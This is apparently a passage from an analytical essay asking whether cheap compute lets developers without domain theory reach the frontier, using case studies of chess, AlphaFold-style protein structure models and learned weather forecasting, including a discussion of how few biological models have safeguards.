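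Chess also made it unusually easy to do without domain theory. Because the rules are exact, a program can generate as many games as the available compute allows and determine each result with certainty. AlphaZero's self-play and Fishtest's trials both depend on this. Developers can't copy either method as directly if they have to collect data from the world or if their experts disagree about what counts as a good answer.

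Chess offers little evidence on whether ignorance leads to worse safety practice. An engine that blunders loses a game, so its developers had few safeguards to neglect and no reason to delay a release. The comparison that chess does allow goes against the claim, since Stockfish's volunteers publish their code, tests and training tools, while IBM disclosed much less about Deep Blue. The evidence on failures is more worrying, because superhuman Go programs had a serious weakness that remained after their developers knew about it. But this doesn't show that better understanding would have prevented the weakness, because nobody has built an equally strong Go program that people understand well.

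## Protein structure prediction: accurate answers without a theory of folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which are small molecules of 20 kinds. Most proteins fold into a particular three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what they do. Measuring one protein's shape takes months or years of laboratory work. By 2021, researchers had measured the shapes of about 100,000 different proteins but knew the amino-acid sequences of billions. Structure prediction means working out the shape from the sequence.

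In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted protein structures almost as accurately as experiments for most of the proteins in a blind test. Its network contains no explicit theory of how a chain folds. But compute was less important as a substitute for theory than it had been in chess, because AlphaFold 2 relied mostly on measurements that biologists had collected over decades.

### Simulating the physics

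A folded protein is usually near its lowest energy, so a computer can in principle find its shape by simulating the chain until it settles. The program calculates the force on every atom, moves each atom slightly, and repeats. The formula for these forces, called the force field, contains the domain theory.

Each step covers a few femtoseconds, or millionths of a billionth of a second. Many proteins take at least a millisecond to fold, and simulating one millisecond takes 4 × 10^11 steps at 2.5 femtoseconds a step. In 1998, Duan and Kollman simulated a 36-residue piece of protein (a residue is one amino acid in the chain) for one microsecond. The simulation was about 100 times longer than others of the time and took two months on a supercomputer, according to *Bridging Molecular Docking to Molecular Dynamics in Exploring Ligand-Protein Recognition Process*.

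D. E. Shaw Research, a private company in New York, then built Anton, a supercomputer designed only for such simulations. According to *Accelerators for Classical Molecular Dynamics Simulations of Biomolecules*, one part of each Anton chip calculates the forces between atoms and another controls the chip. *Combined approaches from physics, statistics, and computer science* describes Anton as at least ten times faster than conventional computers. Anton simulated one small protein for 100 microseconds as it folded from a stretched-out chain, and another, already folded, for a millisecond.

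Few other groups could afford this. A rival machine, MDGRAPE-4A, cost about $6.5 million to develop. It simulated about a microsecond a day for a system of 100,000 atoms, so simulating a millisecond would have taken nearly three years. Its developers estimated that the newest Anton was 10 to 100 times faster.

According to *Systematic Validation of Protein Force Fields against Experimental Data* (2012), simulations had been of limited use because they took too much computing time and because force fields were not always accurate enough. Anton helped with computing time, but a small error in the force field can still favour the wrong shape, because folding depends on a balance of several forces, none of them dominant. *Recapturing Cooperativity of α‑Helix Formation and Packing in Coarse-Grained Protein Structure Modeling* (2025) reports that simulations of every atom still cover only small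 proteins, even on specialized machines.

In the physicists' approach, compute and theory are complements, though the claim treats them as substitutes. The physicists had the most explicit theory of folding, but they also needed enormous amounts of compute, because getting an answer from that theory takes billions of computational steps. Cheaper compute therefore also helps people who rely on theory.

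### Clues from evolution

The other approach infers a protein's shape from how proteins have evolved. Suppose two residues touch in the folded protein, one with a positive charge and the other with a negative one. A mutation that makes the first negative pushes them apart and damages the protein, but a second mutation that makes the other positive can repair it. Over many generations, residues that touch therefore tend to change together. *Sequence-based calculation of local energetic frustration in proteins* explains that researchers line up versions of the same protein from many species, in a table called a multiple sequence alignment, and look for positions that vary together. About 98 percent of such pairs are close together in the folded protein, according to *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*.

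This is also domain theory, but it is about evolution rather than how a protein chain folds. It became much more useful as genome sequencing got cheaper and the databases grew.

Researchers have tested their prediction methods since 1994 in CASP, a contest held every two years. Entrants receive the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have recently measured but not published. *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* describes how accuracy improved slowly until 2016, while methods still could not accurately predict the structures of the hardest proteins. Accuracy jumped in 2018, when DeepMind entered the first version of AlphaFold, and again in 2020, when it entered the second.

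### What went into AlphaFold 2

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that takes as input the protein's sequence, an alignment of related sequences and, if available, the measured shapes of a few similar proteins.

The first part of the network, the Evoformer, keeps two tables. One holds the alignment, and the other describes how each pair of residues relates in space. Each of the Evoformer's 48 blocks updates both tables, using each to improve the other. Updates to the pair table work on triangles of residues. If A is close to B and B is close to C, A cannot be far from C, so the entries for two sides of a triangle help correct the third.

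The second part, the structure module, converts the tables into a shape. It treats every residue as a separate rigid piece, starts with all the pieces at the same point, and moves and rotates them step by step. The pieces need not stay joined during this, so the module can correct one part of the protein without disturbing the rest. The network then repeats the whole process several times, feeding each result back in as input. It also estimates how accurate each part of its prediction is.

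DeepMind trained the network on measured structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. It then used a trained network to predict the structures of about 350,000 more proteins, kept the confident predictions, and trained a new network on a mix of these and measured structures. Distilling from its own model in this way improved accuracy considerably.

Training took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips. At a top speed of roughly 6 × 10^13 operations a second per core, the run used at most

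128 × (6 × 10^13) × 950,000 seconds ≈ 7 × 10^21 FLOP.

OpenAI used at least 40 times as much compute to train GPT-3 in the same year. One H100 running at top speed could perform the operations in the protein model's final training run in about 2,000 hours, which would cost about $5,500 at the average rental price of October 2026. This figure leaves out failed experiments, earlier versions, sequence searches and salaries, so the whole project cost far more. Still, many universities could have afforded the final run.

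At CASP14, the 2020 contest, AlphaFold 2 had a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.

Jumper and colleagues also measured how much the alignments mattered. Leaving out two large collections of sequences, many from microbes in soil and seawater, lowered the average score by 6.1 points out of 100, about as much as the 6.7 points that Thompson and colleagues associated with ten times the compute. Accuracy also fell sharply when a protein had fewer than about 30 related sequences, but having more than 100 added little.

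DeepMind built some physical knowledge into the network's design, mainly about geometry. It gave the network no formula for hydrogen bonds, which help hold proteins together, but the network learned to place them correctly. A final clean-up with a conventional force field removed small violations of chemistry but did not make the overall shape more accurate.

Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*, credits AlphaFold's success to decades of experimental work and to statistical methods that others had developed gradually. If each of the 100,000 known structures had taken one researcher only six months, together they would have taken 50,000 years of work. AlphaFold 2 used no theory of folding, but its training data was domain knowledge that had been very expensive to produce and that DeepMind could download for free.

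### Who rebuilt it

DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's code and parameters in 2021, but not the code for training it. Other groups built similar systems, and some soon matched DeepMind's next version as well.

| System | Main builders | Year | What it added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoseTTAFold | University of Washington | 2021 | a rival network for predicting protein shapes |
| ESMFold | Meta | 2022 | predictions without alignments |
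| OpenFold | Columbia University and partners | 2022 | open training code |
| AlphaFold 3 | Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs | 2024 | proteins together with drugs, DNA and other molecules |
| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery, a start-up | 2024 | a rival to AlphaFold 3 |
| Boltz-1 | MIT | 2024 | an open rival to AlphaFold 3 |
| Protenix | ByteDance | 2025 | an open reproduction of AlphaFold 3 |
| Boltz-2 | MIT and Recursion | 2025 | estimates of how strongly molecules bind |

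ESMFold uses a language model trained on hundreds of millions of protein sequences, so it can skip the slow search for relatives of each new protein. Its developers used it to predict more than 600 million structures, according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026).

At first, DeepMind offered AlphaFold 3 only through a website, so competitors worked from its published description and released Chai-1, Boltz-1 and Protenix within about eight months. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) later found AlphaFold 3 only slightly more accurate than these three.

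These followers were newcomers who reached the frontier, as the claim describes, but they had DeepMind's method and the same public data, and many of their researchers specialized in proteins or machine learning. They knew a lot about the engineering and had learned much of it by reading.

Most biological models need little compute compared with language models. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* reports training runs from 10^17 FLOP, about a day on one GPU, to 10^24 FLOP, which costs millions of dollars. Even the largest runs used about a hundredth of the compute of frontier language-model runs. Universities built the vast majority of the models that Epoch AI found, though companies built a larger share of the best-known ones. About one in five models started from an existing model, most often Meta's ESM-2.

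Epoch AI considers data a tighter limit than compute in this field. If that is right, cheaper chips alone would not bring many newcomers to the frontier. A new measurement technique or a newly opened data archive could bring more.

### Physics or familiar patterns

Chemistry World's *Exploring AlphaFold’s knowledge of energy landscapes* reports that, after AlphaFold's success, some scientists objected that it had sidestepped the folding problem by finding associations between sequences and known shapes. One reply came from Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022) in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*. They found that AlphaFold could rank candidate shapes for a protein as well as the best available methods, even without an alignment. They concluded that the network had learned something like an energy function, a rule that gives realistic shapes a better score, and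 that it needed the alignment mainly to find the right region to search.

A later experiment with artificial proteins fits this explanation. *In silico evolution of globular protein folds from random sequences* (2025) reports a simulation that evolved a protein with a shape unknown in nature. AlphaFold 3's confidence in its prediction was 41.6 out of 100 from the sequence alone and 95.9 when it also received an alignment of the protein's simulated relatives. These are confidence scores, not measured errors, so they don't prove the second prediction was right.

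*Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins* (2025) found that AlphaFold's scores correlated with the measured strength of binding to one protein, which supports the idea that AlphaFold learned an energy function. But the paper also concluded that this function probably resembles the real one only near the lowest energies, where proteins are folded.

The models do worse on tests that change a protein in ways evolution never would. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, started with an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They changed all 11 residues that touch the ATP and used four models to predict the structure of the altered enzyme with ATP. They also ran physics simulations to estimate how often ATP would remain bound.

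| Residues around the ATP | ATP bound in the simulation | What the four models predicted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| unchanged | 61% | all found roughly the right position |
| smallest amino acid | 42% | all kept ATP in place |
| large, oily amino acid | 0% | two left ATP fully inside the site, and the others stayed biased toward it |
| opposite size and polarity | 0% | all kept ATP in the site |

The second row is weak evidence against the models, because the simulation also left ATP bound 42 percent of the time. The last two rows are much stronger evidence, because several predictions placed atoms on top of one another, which is physically impossible.

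Masters and colleagues made the same three kinds of change to 285 complexes of a protein and a small molecule, then tested AlphaFold 3 on them. In more than half of the complexes it had predicted correctly before the changes, AlphaFold 3 still placed the small molecule in its original position.

They suggest this happens because, after a dozen mutations, the search for related proteins still returns almost the same alignment and templates, so most of the network's input hasn't changed. Lu and Huang (2026), in *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling*, add that developers often train these models only on molecules that do bind. A model then learns where a molecule would sit if it bound, but not that it might not bind at all, so a user who wants to know whether a molecule binds gets only a predicted position.

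Škrinjar and colleagues instead tested four models on 2,600 real complexes released after the models' training data ended, and measured how closely each complex resembled anything in that data. All four models were less accurate on less familiar complexes. A conventional docking program, given the protein's measured shape, did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar complexes, so the unfamiliar ones were not physically harder. On the most familiar complexes, copying the molecule's position from the closest training example was nearly as accurate as AlphaFold 3.

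Boltz-2 was trained on over 25,000 more structures than Boltz-1 but did no better on unfamiliar complexes. The usual tests also consist mostly of familiar cases. In one popular benchmark, 87 percent of the complexes closely resembled the training data, so high scores on it were weak evidence of how well a model would do on new drugs.

Škrinjar and colleagues also suggest how to reconcile these failures with the energy-function result. AlphaFold 2 could learn from billions of protein sequences, which contained evidence about structures nobody had measured. Drug-like molecules have no comparable evolutionary record, and most appear in few measured complexes. The same kind of network may therefore learn a general rule when it has enough varied evidence and memorize examples otherwise.

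The general rule has limits even for whole proteins. Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026), in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, replaced increasing shares of the residues in 200 proteins with amino acids chosen to be disruptive. With 40 percent replaced, AlphaFold 3 still predicted the same overall fold for single-chain proteins, on average. ESMFold's predictions changed after far fewer replacements.

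Feldman and colleagues attribute this to memorized templates, but AlphaFold 3 was just as unresponsive for proteins without close relatives in its training data. They compared each prediction with the model's earlier one, not with a laboratory measurement, so the experiment doesn't show whether ESMFold's new shapes were correct. But some of their proteins are known to switch folds in response to particular mutations, and AlphaFold 3 mostly missed those changes.

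*What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (Hasyim, 2026) found signs of both physics and memorization in Boltz-2. The study estimated how often the model produces each possible shape of a protein, including very rare ones. For the bacterial protein EF-Tu, Boltz-2 produced a half-open shape that is missing from its training data. One physics-based force field supported this shape, though a second did not clearly support it. But when EF-Tu was bound to a molecule that makes it open in nature, Boltz-2 produced a shape near the open form less than once in 100,000 attempts. For a tiny test protein, it produced unfolded shapes 0.0025 percent of the time, compared with about 45 percent in experiments.

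Boltz-2 therefore often reproduces the right shapes but gets their frequencies wrong. This may not matter much to someone who wants one likely structure. Drug searches that used AlphaFold 2's predicted structures found about as many good candidates as those that used measured ones, according to *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*. Wrong frequencies matter more to someone who wants to know whether a mutation will disable a protein or whether a new drug will bind.

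Developers knew something about their trained models from the start. Jumper and colleagues attached a separate structure module to each of AlphaFold 2's 48 blocks to see how the prediction developed. Some proteins reached their final shape within a few blocks, while a difficult protein from the virus that causes COVID-19 needed nearly all of them. AlphaFold 2's confidence scores also predicted its errors fairly well on newly measured proteins, so people can use the scores to find likely errors without being able to explain the network.

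But it becomes less reliable as proteins become less natural. In Feldman and colleagues' test, AlphaFold 3's average confidence was still 0.62 with a fifth of the residues disrupted, and users often treat scores above 0.6 as high. Physics remains useful as a check. Lu and Huang report that physics-based measures helped separate the designs that worked from those that failed in a collection of 3,766 designed proteins with laboratory results. Users therefore still need a theory of folding to catch some of the models' mistakes, even though developers could build the models without one.

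### Few models have safeguards

People could also misuse biological models, for example to help design toxins or alter dangerous viruses. Early in 2025, Epoch AI reported that only about 3 percent of 375 biological models had any safeguards. In its later count of 1,196 models released since September 2024, 3.2 percent had safeguards and 2.5 percent had a documented risk assessment before release.

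Even this figure overstates what specialized developers do, because it includes frontier language models. Of the language models, 95 percent had safeguards, compared with 1.4 percent (about 16) of the other models. Epoch AI counted only safeguards that developers had documented, so it may have missed some, and it did not judge whether the safeguards worked.

Many of these models would be of little use to an attacker, so a low percentage isn't necessarily a sign of negligence. But a 2025 risk index from RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience found high potential for misuse in 23 percent of the most capable biological tools, and more than 60 percent of those were fully open.

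Some developers limited what their models could learn. EvolutionaryScale, a company founded by former Meta researchers, left certain viral and other pathogen data out of the open version of its protein model ESM3. The Arc Institute, a research organization in California, did something similar with Evo 2, which models DNA. Epoch AI points out that anyone who has a model's parameters can train it further on the missing data, so excluding the data makes misuse harder but doesn't prevent it.

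Other measures apply after a model has produced a design. In March 2024, more than 90 scientists who work on protein design signed a set of voluntary commitments. They promised, among other things, to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. Most people need synthetic DNA to make a designed protein, so suppliers can screen designs even when the model is openly available.

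Microsoft researchers found that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that the checkpoint's screening software often missed them, according to EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons*. They worked with suppliers and software makers on a fix before publishing the results in *Science* in October 2025. They could test the screening against what the design models produced without explaining how those models worked.

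Safeguards were somewhat more common in models trained with more compute. Frontier language models use the most compute and nearly all have safeguards, as do ESM3 and Evo 2, which are among the largest biological models. Regulation may partly explain this. A US executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, though President Trump revoked it in January 2025. But frontier language models also belong to rich companies under close public scrutiny. These companies usually run the models on their own computers, so they can filter requests and answers, which a university can't do once it has released a model for others to run.

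Safeguards are less closely linked to understanding, and developers who know more domain theory may even add fewer of them. Specialists who build protein models generally know more about proteins than language-model companies do, yet they have added far fewer safeguards. There is also little sign that knowledge of the trained model explains the difference, since nobody can fully explain either kind of model.

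Perceived danger better explains developers' precautions. The data that developers removed covered viruses and other pathogens, not proteins in general, and the language-model companies tightened their protections in 2025 after deciding that their systems might help novices cause serious harm. But these perceptions can be wrong, and *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* argues that researchers still lack basic measurements of what specialized models can do. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) also warns that AI agents operating biological tools may create greater dangers than either would alone, and most of the tools they could use have no safeguards.

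## Weather forecasting: outsiders with one processor, then the weather centres

In early 2022, Ryan Keisler trained a global weather model on a single GPU for about $370. On coarse measures of accuracy, it generally beat the US weather service's physics model. Within four years, that service and its European counterpart were running learned models of their own. The newcomers needed engineering knowledge but little meteorological theory, because a physics model had already produced their training data. The weather centres used their knowledge of that theory to find out where the new models go wrong.

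### Forecasting with equations

A conventional forecasting program divides the atmosphere into a grid of cells and gives each one a temperature, pressure, humidity and wind. It uses the laws of motion and heat to calculate how these change over the next few minutes, then repeats the calculation until it reaches the date of the forecast. Many clouds are smaller than a cell, so the program estimates their average effect with simpler formulas. A finer grid improves the forecast, but halving the horizontal spacing gives four times as many cells and usually requires time steps half as long, so the computation grows eightfold.

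The program also needs a starting state. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which serves 35 countries, makes one by adjusting an earlier short-range forecast to fit about 60 million observations from satellites, planes, boats, buoys and ground stations (ECMWF, 2025). Forecasters call the result an analysis. Where nobody took a measurement, the physics model supplies the values.

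Small errors in the starting state grow, so weather centres also run an ensemble, a set of forecasts with slight variations. If 15 of 50 forecasts show a storm hitting a city, the estimated chance is 30 percent.

Forecasts improved for decades as observations, physical modelling and computing power all got better, so Thompson and colleagues' regression could not separate the effect of compute from the rest. Experts have to work out each improvement to a physics-based forecasting program, as Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) point out in *GraphCast*, even when they have an archive of past weather, whereas a learned model can use that archive directly.

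### What a learned model does

Keisler (2022), in *Forecasting Global Weather with Graph Neural Networks*, describes a fairly simple example. The network's main input is the state of the atmosphere at one moment. This consists of six quantities (temperature, humidity, three components of wind, and the height at which the air has a given pressure) at 13 levels on a grid of 181 by 360 points:

181 × 360 × 6 × 13 ≈ 5.1 million numbers.

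The network also receives the terrain, a map of land and sea, the sunlight and the day of the year. Its output is the change in each of the 5.1 million numbers over the next six hours, so

state in six hours = state now + network(state now).

The computer feeds the new state back in to go six hours further, and 20 such steps make a five-day forecast.

For training, Keisler started from past dates and ran the network forward for up to three days. Training then adjusted the network to reduce

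error = average of weight × (predicted value − recorded value)².

The weights reflect the area each grid point represents and how much each quantity normally changes in three hours. Keisler found that adjusting for the normal change was one of the most important choices. The procedure did not require the network to conserve energy or momentum.

### The outsiders

Keisler was the paper's only author and listed no institution. Training took 5.5 days on one A100 GPU, and the model produced a five-day forecast in 0.8 seconds. Its forecasts for 2020 were generally more accurate than those of the US physics model and less accurate than those of ECMWF's.

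That comparison needs some care because Keisler's forecasts started from a record that could include observations from up to 12 hours later, though he shifted his results by six hours to compensate. He also compared the models on a grid of about one degree, or 110 kilometres, while the weather centres forecast in much finer detail.

He knew how to build the model but was candid that he could explain little about how it worked once trained. He had reached his design through many small experiments, so he could not say with confidence which choices had made it work. The model did better when he trained it on a coarse grid before a finer one, "for reasons we do not understand". Forecasts longer than about six days developed a pattern of hexagons, which he attributed to the network's internal grid.

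Keisler attributed the result partly to better hardware. His GPU had 40 gigabytes of memory, compared with 11 to 32 in the machines used for two earlier attempts, so he could train a larger model on a denser grid.

Larger teams soon caught up with ECMWF. In 2021, researchers wrote that AI needed "a number of fundamental breakthroughs" to beat conventional forecasting. A year later, Bi, Xie and colleagues at Huawei's cloud-computing division reported in *Pangu-Weather* (2022) that their model had beaten it, and Google DeepMind's GraphCast followed within weeks.

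| Model | Built by | Training | Grid spacing | Running time on one chip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keisler's model | one person | 1 GPU for 5.5 days | 110 km | 0.8 seconds for five days |
| Pangu-Weather | Huawei Cloud | 192 GPUs for about 15 days per network, with four networks | 28 km | 1.4 seconds per run |
| GraphCast | Google DeepMind | 32 TPUs for about four weeks | 28 km | under a minute for ten days |

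Keisler paid about $2.80 an hour for his GPU. At that price, GraphCast's final training run would have cost about $60,000, and training Pangu-Weather's four networks would have cost about $770,000. Both models were trained on different chips from his, and the figures exclude failed experiments, but even the larger sum is less than 1 percent of what OpenAI reportedly spent on compute for GPT-4.

A standard test is to predict the height, roughly 5.5 kilometres up, at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about half its value at sea level. For forecasts five days ahead, Pangu-Weather's typical error was about 30 metres, compared with about 34 metres for ECMWF's physics model. GraphCast was more accurate than ECMWF's best single forecast on 90.3 percent of 1,380 combinations of weather variable, altitude and lead time. Most of the exceptions were in the stratosphere, which was given little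 weight in GraphCast's training.

These scores favour blurred forecasts. Suppose a storm is equally likely to pass north or south of a city. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error puts half a storm on each side, which will not happen. Models trained on squared error blur their forecasts in this way, especially several days ahead. To check how much blurring had helped GraphCast, Lam and colleagues blurred both sets of forecasts by whatever amount gave the best score. GraphCast still won 88 percent of the comparisons, so blurring explains little of its lead.

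The newcomers used some domain theory. Bi and colleagues adapted a design from computer vision but made it three-dimensional because processes such as convection depend on height. Lam and colleagues thanked "countless others" at Alphabet and ECMWF for advice.

### The physics in the training data

All three models learned from ERA5, a record of past weather (called a reanalysis) that ECMWF produced by feeding decades of observations through a 2016 version of its physics model. ERA5 describes the whole atmosphere every hour on a complete grid, and anyone can download it.

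AlphaFold 2 had also relied on a public archive, but that archive held laboratory measurements, whereas much of ERA5 is calculated. For a patch of ocean that no instrument was observing in 1985, ERA5 gives the wind that ECMWF's physics model calculated to be most consistent with nearby measurements. A network trained on ERA5 therefore learns partly from measurements of the atmosphere and partly from ECMWF's physics model.

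Keisler showed that a network can learn directly from a physics model's forecasts. He trained a second version of his network on 712 forecasts from the US weather service instead of on past weather. In one example, the network closely predicted how the service's next forecast would differ from its previous one, 22 minutes before the service published the new forecast.

Learned models also usually rely on physics-based modelling each time they run, because they start from a weather centre's analysis. ECMWF noted in 2025 that the vast majority of them depended on its data for both training and starting states. Lam and colleagues wrote that GraphCast should not be regarded as a replacement for conventional forecasting.

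The dependence caused trouble when ECMWF upgraded its physics model. *Implementation of AIFS v2* (Clare, Hahner and colleagues) reports that the new analysis raised the temperature errors of ECMWF's own learned model, AIFS, by up to 20 percent. The new analysis was better, but errors rose because AIFS had learned to work with the old one. ECMWF fixed most of the problem by training AIFS further on data from the new system.

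Newcomers may come to rely less on the weather centres. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a system, run in real time, that makes forecasts directly from observations, without an analysis. If such systems become as accurate as those that start from an analysis, a newcomer will need less theory from the weather centres, though it will still need their observations. For now, ECMWF is preparing a successor to ERA5 and expects to publish the first part towards the end of 2027 (*ERA6 reanalysis is in production*, 2026).

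### What the networks learned

Accurate forecasts do not show whether a network has learned how air moves or only which weather patterns tend to follow which. The answer affects how far to trust it in unfamiliar conditions. Hakim and Masanam (2023) tested this in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* by giving Pangu-Weather artificial situations unlike its training data. They took the average state of the atmosphere for a season, held it steady, and added a disturbance in one place. They expected the effects to appear worldwide at once, because nothing in the training prevented it.

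The effects spread outward at realistic speeds. One test lowered the 500-hectopascal surface by up to 100 metres over part of the North Pacific and left the wind unchanged. Real air would first flow toward the low, and the Earth's rotation would then turn it until it circled the low.

| Time | Depth of the low | Wind in the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| start | 100 m | no disturbance |
| 1 hour | 89 m | about 5 metres a second, toward the low |
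| 3 hours | 74 m | about 10 metres a second, turning clockwise |
| 6 hours | 58 m | nearly parallel to the edge of the low |

They also placed areas of low pressure in Pangu-Weather's tropical Atlantic. Those weaker than about 5 hectopascals did not grow, while stronger ones quickly became hurricanes. One storm that had grown rapidly died out when they reran it with all the moisture removed from the air. Condensing water releases the heat that powers real hurricanes, but Pangu-Weather contains no formula for this heat, so it must have learned the connection between moisture and storm growth from data.

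Hakim and Masanam concluded that the model had encoded realistic physics. But they judged most results by general resemblance to theory and observation, and did not run the same experiments on a physics model. The disturbances they introduced were also fairly large.

Selz and Craig (2023) found that Pangu-Weather fails to reproduce the butterfly effect. In physics models, tiny differences in the starting state grow extremely fast at first, which limits how far ahead anyone can forecast, however good the measurements. A scientist who relied on Pangu-Weather would wrongly conclude that better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely. The model behaved much more like a physics model when the initial differences were as large as the errors in today's estimates of that state, so everyday forecasts, and the scores based on them, would not reveal the problem.

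### Records and the strongest storms

Rare events matter most for safety, and a learned model has few examples of them. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) reports that Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model without the strongest tropical cyclones and found that it could not forecast Category 5 storms, the most intense kind. They concluded that such models cannot extrapolate from weaker storms. Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared forecasts of record-breaking weather worldwide and found that learned models underestimated the records more than ECMWF's physics model did, especially for heat.

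Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that the second comparison was unfair. Its learned models had been trained on squared error, so they forecast an average of the possible outcomes, which rarely reaches record levels. The physics forecast was a single simulation, which can produce an extreme. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) supports this objection. With a score designed to allow for the difference, learned models showed more potential accuracy on record-breaking events than physics models.

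Wessel and colleagues compared forecasts of heat over land in 2022 from two of Google's learned ensemble models, GenCast and FGN (also called WeatherNext 2), with those from ECMWF's physics ensemble. They also tested the physics ensemble after a simple statistical correction of the kind that weather services apply.

| Ensemble | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | Improvement in record forecasts three days ahead |
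| --- | --- | --- |
| Physics | 39–45% | baseline |
| Physics, corrected | 9–16% | 14% |
| GenCast | 11–21% | 21% |
| FGN | 9–17% | 24% |

The last column is based on the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome (1 for a record, 0 otherwise). In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature exceeded every forecast in the physics ensemble, even 12 hours ahead, while the learned models gave a substantial chance to temperatures close to the one observed.

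The correction brought the physics ensemble's share of missed records down to about the same as the learned models'. Many of its misses therefore came from forecasts that were too similar to one another, which is easier to fix than bad physics. But the corrected ensemble predicted records about 1.4 times as often as they happened, while the learned models got the frequency nearly right.

The result also depends on which data the forecasts are checked against. Two ECMWF datasets contained about 620,000 and 800,000 heat records for 2022, but had only about 320,000 in common. The learned models clearly did better on the dataset used to fine-tune them, while results on the other were mixed. They also did better against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, but by a smaller margin. There, 50 to 52 percent of station records exceeded every forecast in the learned models' ensembles, compared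 with 62 to 63 percent for the physics ensemble.

This does not refute Sun and colleagues. Wessel and colleagues counted a temperature as a record if it was higher than any at the same place, month and time of day between 1979 and 2017. A July record in London may be ordinary in Madrid, so a network could have seen many similar temperatures elsewhere. It would have seen no similar example of a storm stronger than any in its training data, and Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out failures of that kind.

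The learned models predict where real cyclones will go better than how strong they will be. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that FGN predicted storm positions better than ECMWF's physics ensemble for about 90 percent of 41 storms in 2025. But FGN and GenCast both underestimated the strongest winds, which the physics ensemble predicted more accurately.

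ERA5 is a likely source of this fault, because it also makes cyclone winds too weak. Google had trained both models further on more recent ECMWF data with stronger winds, yet their predicted intensities stayed close to ERA5's. The models may therefore have learned errors as well as theory from the physics model used to produce ERA5.

### How the weather centres adopted the method

ECMWF and other centres already had a way to judge a newcomer's model. Forecasters use agreed measures to compare each forecast with what happened, which they call verification. Keisler took the official models' scores from a public site run for the World Meteorological Organization. *TIGGE at 20* (Snell, 2026) describes an archive that researchers have used for two decades to compare the ensembles of different centres. Lam and colleagues took ECMWF's storm tracks from that archive. *WeatherBench 2* (2023) set up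 a common test for learned models, with ECMWF's forecasts as a baseline.

ECMWF then built AIFS and ran it four times a day from October 2023, with the forecasts open to everyone. In February 2025 it made the system operational, with round-the-clock support, alongside the physics model. AIFS used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast and improved on physics models by up to 20 percent on some measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones. But its grid spacing was 28 kilometres, compared with 9 for the physics model. An ensemble version followed in July 2025.

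Sixteen months of public trials did not reveal a problem with AIFS's rain and snow forecasts. *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that ECMWF released a new version in August 2025 to correct it.

Scores can also miss physical errors. In the first version of AIFS, air in the upper atmosphere rose and sank too fast, and the model did not correctly form the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Clare and colleagues corrected this in the second version, but the forecasts did not score better, so someone who looked only at the scores would have had no reason to notice the fault. ECMWF's staff found it because they knew how the tropical atmosphere should behave. They have also put some domain theory back into the design, such as a rule that rainfall cannot be negative.

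The US weather service, part of NOAA, took a similar route in December 2025. It built its learned models on work from Google DeepMind, according to Unofficial Networks (2025). ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026) reports that the new ensemble of 31 forecasts needs 9 percent of the computing power of the physics ensemble and stays useful for 18 to 24 hours longer. NOAA also combines the two into an ensemble of 62 forecasts. This has consistently beaten either one alone in early tests, so the learned models have not made the physics forecasts redundant.

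On 4 December 2026, ECMWF announced experimental learned forecasts for a harder problem, predicting weather up to six weeks ahead, according to *AIFS-SUBS* (Snell, 2026). But the weather centres had not overtaken everyone. In September, *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reported that, for the second season running, Google DeepMind's model was predicting hurricane tracks more accurately than any other public model and the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts.

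### Why newcomers did not lower the standard

Weather forecasting supports the first part of the claim about cheap compute, because people who knew little meteorological theory matched the leading physics models within about a year, using training runs that many universities could have afforded. But the best-placed newcomer in 2026 is one of the richest companies in the world.

The predicted decline in safety practice did not happen. Keisler, Huawei and Google published their methods, and Huawei and Google also released trained models, so experts could test them. Weather centres could compare a learned model with their own physics model before relying on it, and they kept the physics model running afterwards. Forecasts are also easier to test because the actual weather is known within days.

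The builders' lack of meteorological theory did less harm because the people responsible for the forecasts knew it. That protection depends on who issues the warnings. A company selling forecasts directly to the public could have used the same $370 method without comparing the results with a physics model or employing anyone who knew what a Hadley circulation looks like.

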